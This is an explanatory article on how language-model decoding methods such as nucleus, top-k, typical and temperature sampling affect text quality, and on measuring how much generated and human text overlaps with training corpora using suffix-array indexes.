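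In a test of prediction that is a minor flaw, but during generation the risk recurs at every step. If a share b of the probability is bad at each step, a text of n tokens avoids all bad tokens with probability

(1 − b)ⁿ

If each token has a probability b = 0.05 of being bad, a 200-token text contains ten bad tokens on average, and the probability that it contains none is about 0.00004. At b = 0.01, that probability rises to about 0.13. In Aboulalaâ's example, with b = 0.03 and 500 tokens, it is about two in ten million. A single bad token can also make the rest of the text worse, because the model then has to continue a text unlike those it trained on, which Holtzman and colleagues describe as the model confusing itself.

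The calculation is simplified, because errors probably cluster at some steps, models sometimes recover from an odd word, and the tail also contains good tokens, such as rare surnames and technical terms. The calculation still shows why a share of bad tokens that barely affects a model's test score can spoil nearly every long sample.

### Why a fixed number of tokens is the wrong cut

The number of reasonable tokens varies greatly from step to step, and a fixed k cannot adjust to this. Aboulalaâ contrasts "The capital of France is", where one token has nearly all the probability, with "The story begins with", where many tokens are acceptable.

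Suppose that 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.001 at one step, and that a single token has a probability of 0.98 at another. At the first step, top-k sampling with k = 40 keeps only 4% of the probability, discards 960 equally good tokens and makes each remaining token 25 times as likely as before. At the second, it keeps 39 tokens besides the top one, most of them probably wrong. Raising k to 640 keeps 64% of the probability at the first step, but also keeps 639 doubtful tokens at the second. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 would keep 950 tokens at the first step and only the top token at the second. According to Holtzman and colleagues, the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens.

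This fits the perplexities in the table. With k = 40 the text is too predictable, with a perplexity of 6.88. With k = 640 the perplexity is close to the human average, but partly because steps with too few candidates offset steps with too many. Holtzman and colleagues report that large values of k often produced passages whose likelihood varied widely, which they interpret as a sign of incoherence.

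### How much the match proves

Nucleus text has a perplexity of 13.13, close to the 12.38 of human text, but p is adjustable. Perplexity is 22.73 at p = 1, which is pure sampling, and approaches the 1.50 of greedy decoding as p falls towards 0, so some p in between will give a perplexity near the human figure. Temperature and top-k can also be tuned this way. Perplexity was 10.25 at temperature 0.9 and 22.73 at 1.0, and it was 6.88 at k = 40 and 13.82 at k = 640. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods can reach human perplexity, but claim that temperature and top-k sampling produce less coherent text at the settings that do so.

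A value of p that suits one model and one kind of text may also work badly for others. Wiher and colleagues had two versions of GPT-2 write stories with p = 0.85, which is within the range earlier research had recommended. For the small version, the nucleus stories had a perplexity of 5.52, much further from the 23.83 of human stories than the 30.43 of pure samples. For the medium version, nucleus stories (6.33) and pure samples (32.98) were about equally far from human stories (19.28).

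Statistics that nobody used to choose p are better evidence. At p = 0.95, GPT-2 Large also came close to human text in phrase overlap and loop rate, which a match in average perplexity would not guarantee. But top-k sampling with k = 640 did as well on both. The two methods differ mainly in HUSE, where nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and top-k scored 0.94. Holtzman and colleagues computed these scores from 200 passages per method, each rated by 20 people, and their results table gives no margin of error. Such a small gap is weak evidence that nucleus sampling is better than top-k sampling with a well-chosen k.

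When Holtzman and colleagues first applied HUSE directly, nucleus and top-k sampling both scored nearly 0, although the human judges preferred their text. Both methods exclude tokens that human writers sometimes use, so they give probability zero to any passage that contains even one of them. If people chose a token outside the nucleus at only 1% of steps, about 87% of human passages of 200 tokens would contain at least one. A classifier given each passage's probability could identify all of these as human.

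To get around this, the researchers generated the passages for HUSE from a blend of the truncated distribution and the original one, with a weight of 0.1 on the original. At p = 0.95 the blend draws a token from outside the nucleus at up to 0.5% of steps, so up to 63% of 200-token passages would contain a token that real nucleus sampling could not produce. The score of 0.97 is therefore for a softened version of the method. The adjustment seems reasonable, since a score near 0 for text that people like is a poor guide to its quality. But the original score also reflects a real difference, because nucleus sampling never produces the very surprising words that occasionally appear in human text, and a statistical test can always detect this with enough text.

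Wiher and colleagues doubt that the choice among sampling methods matters as much as the 2019 results suggested. They had people rate texts from several tasks, including stories, summaries and dialogue. The clearest difference was between methods that search for probable text and methods that sample. Differences within each group were less consistent.

### What a probability threshold can guarantee

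Why should removing unlikely tokens help, given that the model's errors could lie anywhere? Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a cut-off can exclude every impossible token if the model's errors are limited in one particular way. Write P*(v) for the true probability of a token and P(v) for the model's. Assume that the model never underestimates a log probability by more than δ, so that for every token

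P(v) ≥ e^(−δ) × P*(v)

If a token never occurs in this context, the other tokens share all the true probability, so the model must give them at least e^(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for the impossible token. Any token to which the model gives more than 1 − e^(−δ) must therefore have a true probability above zero, and a method that samples only such tokens never produces an impossible one.

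The quantity 1 − e^(−δ) is the largest fraction by which the model underestimates any token's true probability. If the model underestimates no token's probability by more than 10%, a threshold of 0.10 is safe.

Nucleus sampling's implicit threshold is the probability of the least likely token it keeps. In the example "They flew to" with p = 0.8, that token is "Rome" at 0.15, so the guarantee covers it if the model never underestimates a token's probability by 15% or more. At the open step with 1,000 equal tokens, the threshold is 0.001, so the guarantee would require the model to be accurate to within 0.1% for every token in the vocabulary, which no real model is likely to achieve. Finlayson and colleagues regard methods that move the threshold from step to step as heuristics for guessing when the model's errors are smaller. That guess may be good at open steps, where all the probabilities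 are small, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The guarantee also covers only whether a token is possible. A token that people would write once in a billion such contexts counts as possible, even if the model gives it a probability of 5%. And because it is unclear what the "true" distribution of language is, Finlayson and colleagues use the distribution behind internet text instead. The theorem gives a reason to discard tokens below a threshold, but it can't explain why p = 0.95 brings perplexity close to the human value.

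Any threshold that removes a bad token also removes the good tokens ranked below it. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of these misrankings to the softmax bottleneck. A model computes the scores for its whole vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens, from a single vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It therefore cannot set every score independently, and raising the score of one token also raises the scores of others. They designed a method that uses the model's output layer to identify which tokens could have received their probability from this limitation alone. After the word "Taylor", for example, it rejects some implausible continuations to which GPT-2 XL gives high probability and keeps plausible ones with lower probability. In pilot tests, the method outperformed ordinary thresholds when the settings were close to greedy. The bottleneck is only one source of error, and they present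 these experiments as a first step.

### Typical sampling and the entropy of the next word

Another explanation uses the information content of a token, −log P(v), which is higher for unlikely tokens. Its average over the next-token distribution is the entropy. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Locally Typical Sampling* that people try to communicate efficiently without being misunderstood, and so avoid words that carry far more or far less information than this average.

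They tested this on human reference texts from three generation tasks by measuring the gap between each word's information content and the entropy at that point. The gaps formed a sharp peak near zero. They also cite their earlier finding that text from several popular decoding methods carries less information than this because its words are too probable.

Their method, locally typical sampling, ranks tokens by how close their information content is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In the example "They flew to", the entropy is about 1.37 in natural logarithms:

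| Token | Probability | Information content | Distance from the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.02 |
| Rome | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| Paris | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Cairo | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| Oslo | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.63 |

With a total probability of 0.8, typical sampling keeps "New", "Rome" and "Paris", as does a nucleus of 0.8. With a total of 0.35, it keeps only "New" and "Rome", whereas a nucleus of 0.35 would contain only "Paris", the most probable token. Meister and colleagues note that the two methods select the same tokens when only a few next words are reasonable. On this account, nucleus sampling works because it removes tokens that carry far too much information, but it keeps those that carry too little, which would explain why its text can still be somewhat too predictable.

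The experiments support this only in part. Meister and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a collection of stories and compared the methods on perplexity, vocabulary, human ratings and MAUVE. MAUVE uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters and compares how human and generated texts are distributed over the clusters. A score of 1 means the two distributions match.

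| Source of the stories | Perplexity | MAUVE | Zipf coefficient | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 16.33 | – | 1.09 | 4.12 |
| Pure sampling | 25.67 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 4.13 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 7.75 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 4.09 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 11.65 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 4.13 |
| Typical, total 0.2 | 14.25 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 4.15 |
| Typical, total 0.95 | 11.59 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 4.13 |

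Typical sampling with a total of 0.2 came closest to human perplexity and had the highest human rating, but by far the lowest MAUVE score. Pure sampling was furthest from human perplexity but closest to the human Zipf coefficient. The human ratings, with a standard error of 0.02, hardly distinguish the methods from one another or from the human authors. Which method is most like human writing therefore depends on the statistic used.

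### With a prompt and without one

Perplexity has a further weakness as a target because it is an average over separate texts. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, took 3,000 web texts and replaced more and more of them with copies of a single one. Perplexity under a fixed GPT-2 model fell from 14.1 to 8.9, which would usually count as an improvement, while a measure of word variety within each text barely changed. MAUVE depends heavily on how texts end, because it usually represents a text by the model's internal state at the last token. When the researchers removed the last eight tokens from every text, the gap between two models' MAUVE scores shrank from 0.168 to 0.024.

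Their alternative, SOL, represents each text by the model's internal states at every token and measures how far one collection of texts would have to shift to become the other. A distance of 0 means that the two collections are identical. The researchers compared SOL and MAUVE with human judgements of text from eight combinations of GPT-2 model and decoding method. SOL matched the judges' ranking of how human-like the texts seemed slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.881 against MAUVE's 0.857.

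They also used both measures to compare decoding methods on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 5,000 documents of the kind of web text it was trained on. In one test, the model continued the first 35 tokens of each document, up to 256 tokens in all. In the other, it started from only the marker that separates documents.

| Start | Method | MAUVE (higher is closer) | SOL (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
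| First 35 tokens of a document | Greedy decoding | 0.0697 | 3.7755 |
| | Pure sampling | 0.9407 | 0.5083 |
| | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.9607 | 0.2712 |
| Empty | Pure sampling | 0.8832 | 0.8358 |
| | Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.8740 | 0.9072 |

With a prompt, nucleus sampling was clearly closer to the web text than pure sampling, with little more than half its SOL distance. From an empty start, pure sampling was closer on both MAUVE and SOL distance, but by a much smaller margin. The MAUVE scores differed by 0.009, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.007 on each, and the SOL distances differed by 0.071, with uncertainties of 0.025 and 0.028.

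Kornhardt and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possibility is that, without a prompt, the first few tokens determine what kind of document follows, so truncating the distribution at those steps removes the rarer kinds of web page. When the model continues real documents, the openings already supply that variety, and the main risk is that a stray token spoils a sensible continuation. Holtzman and colleagues based their main results on continuations of real openings, the setting that favours nucleus sampling here.

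In a separate test, Kornhardt and colleagues varied the temperature. Generated text was closest to real text at a temperature of around 0.9 to 1.0, whichever model they used to represent the texts, and the distance grew above and below that range. A slightly lower temperature may therefore have some of the same effect as cutting off the least likely tokens.

### Whether newer models need the cut

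All these comparisons with human text used GPT-2, a 2019 model whose pure samples were more surprising than human writing. Newer models may differ from human text in the opposite direction, like the OLMo model whose continuations were less varied than its training data. If a model's distribution is already too narrow, removing the tail narrows it further and moves its statistics away from those of human text.

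*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the tail still does harm. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school maths problems and multiple-choice questions, each with one checkable answer. The study compared plain temperature sampling with four cut-off rules: nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, top-k with k = 40, top-nσ, and min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

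The full comparison covered six of the models that kept their accuracy as the temperature rose. No cut-off rule reliably improved on plain sampling for any of them at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest measured gain was 3.3 percentage points, but with only 50 questions per task, the true gain could be as large as 9 points.

The low-probability tail seems to do much less harm in these models than in GPT-2. A typical answer to one of the multiple-choice questions was about 400 tokens long. If 1% of the probability at each step had gone to tokens that could ruin an answer, fewer than 2% of the answers would have avoided them. These models must either give such tokens far less probability or recover from them when they occur, but La Rosa's results don't show which.

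The tail had not disappeared, though. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on the multiple-choice questions. Most of the extra failures were answers that ran to the length limit or never stated a result. Among the Llama-3.1-8B answers that hit that limit at 1.3, all those La Rosa audited had degenerated into incoherent text. For the four of these models in the full comparison, every cut-off rule improved accuracy at 1.3, and the best rule for each model brought it to within six points of its level at 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B had already lost 8 points at a temperature of 1.0, where min-p and top-nσ each raised its accuracy by about 11 points. Hermes-3-8B, which has the same base model but different post-training, lost half as much as Llama-3.1-8B between 0.7 and 1.3. The reliability of the tail therefore seems to depend on post-training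 as well as model size.

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports that nucleus sampling, top-k and min-p break down at extreme temperatures. La Rosa points out that in the same experiments the three methods scored within a point of one another on school maths at a temperature of 1.0, and their scores diverged only above 2. For current models, truncation therefore seems useful mainly as protection against high temperatures.

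La Rosa did not test open-ended writing, and correct answers do not show that a model's prose is human-like. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) measured likeness to human style in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, but did not vary p. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres, in English and Czech, and compared the models' continuations with the human authors' own. For English they used six dimensions of style that linguists derive from grammatical features, such as conversational versus informational and narrative versus non-narrative. They scaled each difference between model and human text by how much the two halves of the same human text differed.

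The researchers found no systematic effect of temperature. Versions of one model at temperatures 0 and 1 usually had profiles closer to each other than to those of other models. This is compatible with the GPT-2 results, because counts of pronouns and verb tenses can stay the same while the choice of individual words becomes far more predictable. The comparison also leaves out some of the worst greedy output, because the researchers had to exclude some models at temperature 0 in Czech, where they repeated a single sentence or paragraph indefinitely.

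At least one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did depend heavily on temperature. When used to continue text directly without a chat format, it did very well in English at temperature 1 and ranked second to last at temperature 0. Training made a more consistent difference. Base models were often closer to human style than instruction-tuned ones. The best English result came from the base version of Llama 3.1, whose continuations differed from the originals about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts.

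## How much context is copied from training data, and how randomness shortens it

To measure how much of a text repeats the training data, researchers usually find, for each token, the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the data. They can then compare these lengths across decoding methods and with those in human writing.

### Copied context length and effective n

Write cnt(x) for the number of times a run of tokens x occurs in the training data. The copied context length at token t is

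L(t) = the largest k for which cnt(wₜ₋ₖ₊₁ … wₜ) > 0

and it is 0 if the token itself never occurs there. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, call it the non-novel suffix length and illustrate it with characters in place of tokens. Their training data is "hello$world$", where the dollar sign marks the end of a document, and the text under test is "lloyd".

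Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a slightly different quantity. Their effective n for a token is one plus the length of the longest run that ends just before the token and occurs in the data:

effective n(t) = 1 + L(t − 1), with L(0) = 0

| Character | Longest run ending there that is in the data | Copied context length | Effective n |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | l | 1 | 1 |
| l | ll | 2 | 2 |
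| o | llo | 3 | 3 |
| y | none | 0 | 4 |
| d | d | 1 | 1 |

The copied context lengths average 1.4 and effective n averages 2.2. Effective n is the length of the matching context before the token, plus one for the token itself, whether or not that token fits the data. For example, "y" has an effective n of 4 because "llo" is in the data, although "lloy" is not. The copied context length also depends on which token was chosen. It equals effective n when the token continues the match and is smaller when the token breaks it.

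Over a long text, the average effective n is almost exactly one higher than the average copied context length, so comparing results from the two papers requires subtracting one from the effective n. The copied context length can rise by at most one with each token but can fall by any amount in a single step.

A short run of tokens can match the training data by chance, so "copied" is a technical term here. If each token in a run has, on average, a 1 in 30 chance of following the ones before it, a particular run of seven tokens has a probability of about 1 in 22 billion, and a collection of 360 billion tokens should contain it about 16 times. A run of eight should occur about once in every two collections of that size. This rough calculation explains why new human writing constantly overlaps with a large corpus for several tokens at a time. Lengths measured against corpora of very different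 sizes are also not comparable, because a larger corpus contains longer chance matches.

### Searching hundreds of billions of tokens

Checking every run in a text against every position in the data would take far too long. Liu and colleagues use a suffix array, a list of all the positions in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each one. For "hello$world$", with the dollar sign sorted before the letters, the list looks like this:

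| Row | Starting position | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $ |
| 2 | 6 | $world$ |
| 3 | 11 | d$ |
| 4 | 2 | ello$world$ |
| 5 | 1 | hello$world$ |
| 6 | 10 | ld$ |
| 7 | 3 | llo$world$ |
| 8 | 4 | lo$world$ |
| 9 | 5 | o$world$ |
| 10 | 8 | orld$ |
| 11 | 9 | rld$ |
| 12 | 7 | world$ |

Sorting puts all the occurrences of a run next to one another in a block. The letter "l" occurs three times, in rows 6 to 8, and "ll" once, in row 7. To find where the block starts, the program looks at the middle row, checks whether the run comes before or after it in the alphabet, discards the half that can't contain the start, and repeats. A second search finds where the block ends, and the distance between the two ends is the count. For 360 billion tokens, each search takes about 39 steps, and a corpus four times as large needs two more.

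The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the sorted list. An index of 360 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.5 terabytes and can stay on disk. Liu and colleagues report that counting how often a run of tokens occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and that a run of 1,000 tokens takes about as long as a run of two.

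Measuring the copied context length means finding the longest matching run, and two shortcuts speed up the search. If a run occurs in the data, so does every shorter run inside it, so a program can try the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens until one fails, then narrow down the length between the last success and the first failure. Because the length rises by at most one per token, the result for one token also limits the search for the next. On the 360-billion-token index, this cut the time to compute a token's probability from 90 milliseconds to 12 for consecutive tokens.

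Merrill and colleagues use a different data structure to track the longest match in a single pass through the text, and the time this takes does not grow with the size of the corpus. The structure takes 29 bytes per token, about four times as much as the suffix array. Liu, the lead author of the suffix-array work, later helped to build an index that needs a twelfth of the suffix array's storage but takes about a second per query. This index covers 83 terabytes of text, including the web pages that Common Crawl collected between January and July 2025 (Liu, 2025, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*).

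All these tools find only exact matches, so they can miss copies in which a curly quotation mark or a moved line break changes the tokens. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took twelve passages from the middle of six classic novels and lengthened each one a word at a time, up to 40 words, counting its copies in the training data of the OLMo-2 models. Most counts held steady. A minority fell to a tenth or less past 25 words, and one reached zero by the tenth word, although the novels are certainly in the data. A paragraph of 140 words typically had no exact match. If a model reproduced such a paragraph in a slightly different format, these tools could therefore record several shorter copies.

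### Why randomness shortens a match

Suppose that the end of a text matches a passage in the training data, and that the model gives a probability q to the token that continues the match. Assume, for simplicity, that q stays the same at every step. Under pure sampling the probability that the match continues for exactly k more tokens is qᵏ(1 − q), and the expected number of further tokens is

q / (1 − q)

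If each sampled token continues the copied passage with probability q, the expected run is q/(1 − q) tokens, or 1.5 tokens for q = 0.6. This expression is also the odds of continuing the passage rather than leaving it. Temperature raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. If the only other candidate has a probability of 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the odds and lengthens the expected run from 1.5 to 2.25 tokens. Greedy decoding continues the passage as long as the matching token ranks first, even if its probability is only 0.51.

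The effect depends on how the remaining probability is spread. The table compares one alternative token at 0.4 with forty at 0.01 each, again with q = 0.6. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Decoding method | Expected further run, one rival | Expected further run, forty rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 |
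| Temperature 0.5 | 2.25 | 90 |
| Greedy decoding | no end | no end |

Nucleus sampling has no effect when the token that matches the training data has one likely alternative, because both tokens are inside the nucleus. When the alternatives are all unlikely, it removes some of them and makes the matching token more likely. A low temperature suppresses unlikely alternatives much more strongly. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before renormalising, which turns 0.01 into 0.0001.

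The differences also widen as q rises. With q = 0.95 and one alternative token, the expected run is 19 tokens under pure sampling and 361 at a temperature of 0.5. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only the matching token here, so it would follow the passage just as greedy decoding does.

Reducing randomness lengthens matches with the training data only where the matching token is the most likely one. If the matching token had a probability of 0.4 at every step and the only alternative had 0.6, the expected match would be 0.67 tokens long under pure sampling, 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5 and zero under greedy decoding.

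Real text differs from the illustration in a few ways. The probability q changes from token to token, and it probably rises as the match gets longer, because a long context leaves fewer sensible continuations. When a match is short, several tokens may continue it, since many passages in the training data begin the same way, and q is then their combined probability. A token that breaks a long match seldom reduces the copied context length to zero, because the last few tokens, including the new one, usually occur somewhere else in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens.

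### How strongly models favour the matching token

The effect of lower randomness on match length in practice therefore depends on how often models prefer tokens that continue a match. Merrill and colleagues tested this with Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They took 5,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each from the Pile's validation set and recorded the model's loss on each token, which equals the token's information content, −log P.

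For each length n, they took tokens preceded by a run of n − 1 tokens that occurred in the training data. They compared the tokens that continued the match, so that the whole n-gram occurred in the training data, with those that did not. For n-grams longer than 10 tokens, the average loss was roughly 50% lower for tokens that continued the match.

Halving the loss raises the probability to its square root, for example from about 0.14 at a loss of 2 to about 0.37 at a loss of 1. The more often an n-gram occurred in the training data, the lower the loss on its last token. Merrill and colleagues suggest that this may explain why less random decoding copies more. Pythia gives extra probability to tokens that complete training n-grams, but it also gives a lot to other tokens, and methods such as top-k and nucleus sampling remove some of these competing tokens.

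Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the lower loss on n-grams from the training data may have causes other than memory. A natural phrase is easy to predict and also likely to have occurred in that data. For example, a model would easily predict "hand" after "on the other" even if it had seen the phrase only a few times.

Nik Khah tried to separate the two causes by giving the same 747 sentences from novels to an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model, whose training data contain different numbers of copies of each sentence. If exposure made a sentence easier to predict, the model trained on more copies of it should have the lower loss. Within each book the effect had the expected direction, but for models with about 7 billion parameters the rank correlation was only −0.08, or less than 1% of the variance. Nik Khah also replaced one word in some sentences with a near-synonym. The models gave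 the original a higher probability in over 90% of cases, by about the same margin whether it had appeared once in the training data or a hundred times. They therefore seem to favour the original word because it fits better, rather than because they memorised it.

These tests cover whole sentences, most of them with fewer than a thousand copies, so memorisation could still explain some of Pythia's lower loss. The cause matters when deciding whether a long match counts as memorisation, but it hardly affects how long the matches are. If the model favours the matching token for any reason, a lower temperature or a smaller nucleus will make it favour that token more.

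### Overlap between human writing and a corpus

Liu and colleagues used their index to measure effective n in human and generated text. Their reference corpus was the training part of the Pile, which contains 360 billion tokens under Llama 2's tokenizer. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers, program code, court opinions and emails. For the human text, they took 50 documents from each source in the Pile's validation set and cut each document to at most 1,024 tokens, giving about 50,000 tokens per source.

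A validation document that also occurs in the training set would match the training copy from beginning to end, so the researchers removed every training document in which at least 80% of the 13-grams also occurred in the Pile's validation or test sets. This removed 0.6% of all documents and 5.3% of those from the code-sharing site GitHub. The filter would miss a long document that contains a validation text as a small part, so some long matches in the human text may still be duplicates.

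For each token they also computed the prediction of what they call an ∞-gram model, which contains no neural network. It finds the longest run c that ends just before the token and occurs in the corpus, and looks at what came next:

P∞(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) = cnt(c wₜ) / cnt(c)

In the 1.4-trillion-token corpus, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times and is always followed by "Approach", so the ∞-gram model gives "Approach" a probability of 1. In the toy example, the model would wrongly predict the end of the document after "llo", where the text continues with "y". The researchers counted the model as agreeing with a text at a token if it gave that token a probability above 0.5.

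In the human text, the median effective n was 7 and the mean was 9.1, which correspond to copied context lengths of about 6 and 8. The mean is higher because a few matches are very long. More than 90% of tokens had an effective n of at least 5. People who were not copying from the corpus thus typically wrote text whose last six tokens already appeared somewhere in it, so any estimate of how much a model copies needs a human baseline.

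The ∞-gram model agreed with 47% of the human tokens, compared with 29% for a model that always used the previous four tokens. Agreement was above 75% where the effective n was 16 or more. For more than half of all tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation of the matching run, and agreement on these tokens was 75%. How often the run occurred made little difference to agreement. The correct predictions were often the rest of a long word such as "hippopotamus", the next word of a common phrase, or the rest of a name, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". The ∞-gram model did worse on facts, such as the first token of a name. Much of the overlap between human writing and the corpus therefore consists of spelling, set phrases and names, which any fluent writer would share.

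The researchers gave each kind of source equal weight, so chat logs from a software forum counted as much as ordinary web pages. The averages would probably be different for web text alone.

### Overlap in generated text

To generate text, Liu and colleagues gave models the first 50 tokens of each validation document and let them continue until they ended the text or reached the length of the original. They used the three Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and four older models, GPT-J (6 billion) and three sizes of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion, 1.3 billion and 125 million). GPT-J and GPT-Neo split text into tokens differently from Llama 2, so the researchers built a second index of the Pile for them.

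*Infini-gram* (2024) compared all three decoding methods on Llama 2 70B. The published paper does not give the settings, but its first version labels the plots "greedy", "p=0.8" and "t=1.0". The temperature sampling was therefore pure sampling, and the nucleus was fairly narrow.

More randomness lowered effective n and reduced agreement with the ∞-gram model. Effective n was higher under greedy decoding than in human text, and its distribution was closest to the human one under nucleus sampling. Pure sampling produced shorter matches than nucleus sampling and was further from the human distribution, so its matches were presumably shorter than those in human text. The run-length illustration predicts this order for a model that usually favours the matching token.

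The paper shows these results as histograms. It gives no average effective n for any of the generated texts and no measure of how far each distribution was from the human one, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were. A difference of half a token in the mean would matter little, but a group of greedy texts with matches of several hundred tokens would matter even if the mean hardly changed.

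Under greedy decoding, larger models had a slightly higher effective n and agreed more with the ∞-gram model. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models memorise more and are more inclined to copy word for word. Larger models are also better at predicting ordinary phrases, which would raise both figures. Agreement was higher for GPT-J and GPT-Neo than for Llama 2, probably because GPT-J and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile itself.

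### Unexplained dips under greedy decoding

In human text, agreement with the ∞-gram model rises with effective n, since a longer matching context predicts the next token better. It also rose almost steadily in text generated by Llama 2 70B with nucleus or pure sampling. Under greedy decoding, agreement fluctuated, more so for the smaller models. For Llama 2 7B the fluctuations were regular, with sharp drops at an effective n of 20, 24, 28 and 32. Liu and colleagues tested whether the drops were due to chance and got a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁹.

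They suspected that the positional embeddings, which represent each token's position in the text, caused the dips, and they invited others to investigate. Liu repeated the suspicion and the invitation in the 2025 doctoral thesis but did not test the idea, so the dips were still unexplained then.

Loops are another possible cause. Suppose a greedy text repeats a four-token phrase for a thousand tokens, and the longest stretch of that repetition in the Pile is 19 tokens. Once every four tokens, the last 19 tokens of the text match that whole stretch. The passages in the Pile then continue differently, since otherwise the stretch would be longer, so the ∞-gram model makes a wrong prediction at an effective n of 20. A single looping text could add more than 200 wrong predictions at that value.

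This would fit with the dips being absent under sampling and stronger in smaller models, since loops are most common in greedy text and in small models. It would not by itself explain why the dips came at every fourth value, unless many loops were one, two or four tokens long. It would also make the p-value much less impressive, because the test treats every token as separate evidence, and the tokens of one loop are nearly identical. Plotting the agreement again without looping passages would show whether loops are responsible.

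### Two inferences about decoding methods

After comparing decoding methods, Liu and colleagues write that similarity to human text is "probably why nucleus sampling is usually preferred" for generating text. They add that greedy decoding "could lead to over-memorization" and to less varied text.

The first inference is doubtful as an explanation of why people adopted nucleus sampling. Holtzman and colleagues argued for the method in 2019 on other grounds, and people could not have chosen it for its effective n against a corpus of this size until there was an index to measure it with. The inference is more plausible as a claim about quality, if readers dislike both text made of stock phrases and text with improbable wording, and effective n happens to reflect both.

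Even then, how closely the output matches human text depends on the value of p, as it does for perplexity. Greedy decoding was above the human level and pure sampling apparently below it, so for almost any model some value of p in between would come close. This experiment used p = 0.8, lower than the 0.9 to 1 that Holtzman and colleagues describe as usual, and a higher p should shorten the matches with training data.

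The mechanism gives the second inference better support, since greedy decoding always picks the token that matches the training data when that token ranks first. But the experiment measures overlap, and set phrases and boilerplate can raise the effective n just as recited passages can. The experiment also does not measure diversity. The loop and phrase-overlap results on GPT-2 are more direct evidence about that.

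Both inferences rest mainly on Llama 2 70B, whose training data Meta has not published. Liu and colleagues note this, although the previous Llama model was trained on web pages, Wikipedia and code, which the Pile also includes. When Llama 2's output matches the Pile, the model may have been trained on that passage or on the same words elsewhere, or it may have produced a common phrase without copying it. It may also have copied passages that the Pile does not contain. Its training data contains two trillion tokens, more than five times the size of the Pile index, so many copies could go undetected.

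*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), which uses the same search tool to study creativity in generated text, limits its main study to the OLMo models because their training data is public. GPT-J and GPT-Neo would also have been suitable, because they were trained on the Pile, so a match with it shows that the words were in their training data. But the side-by-side comparison of greedy decoding, nucleus sampling and pure sampling used Llama 2 70B, whose training data is not public. Merrill and colleagues compared decoding methods on Pythia, which was trained on the corpus in their index, and found that text from nucleus sampling had longer matches than human writing.

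Even when the training data is known, the origin of a sentence remains partly unclear. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that verbatim matches cannot explain how a model combined several sources, for example in a translation, a poem or a chain of reasoning. Other methods estimate how much a training document influenced an output even when the two share no wording. A text with a low effective n could therefore still depend heavily on a few documents, whichever decoding method produced it.

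## Whether nucleus sampling copies as much as people do

In the *Infini-gram* experiment, nucleus sampling came closest to human writing in how much it overlapped with the Pile. Merrill and colleagues used a different model and a different sample of human writing, and found that nucleus sampling copied roughly two to three times as much as people did. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the human text that each group used for comparison.

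### Pythia against its own training data

Merrill and colleagues searched the version of the Pile that Pythia was trained on, which has 334 billion tokens, including duplicates. For each decoding setting, they had Pythia-12B generate 500 texts of 1,000 tokens without a prompt, and averaged the copied context length over all the tokens. They computed the same average for two samples of human writing, each with 500 documents cut to at most 1,000 tokens.

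| Source of the text | Mean copied context length | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.1 | 4.34 | 375 |
| **Human text from after the Pile's cutoff** | **4.74** | **66** |
| Temperature 1.05 | 5.08 | 313 |
| Pure sampling | 6.19 | 376 |
| Top-k, k = 160 | 8.17 | 386 |
| Greedy decoding | 8.40 | 19 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.85 | 1,000 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 9.69 | 902 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |
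| Nucleus, p = 0.85 | 15.02 | 992 |
| **Human text from the Pile's validation set** | **29.94** | **1,000** |

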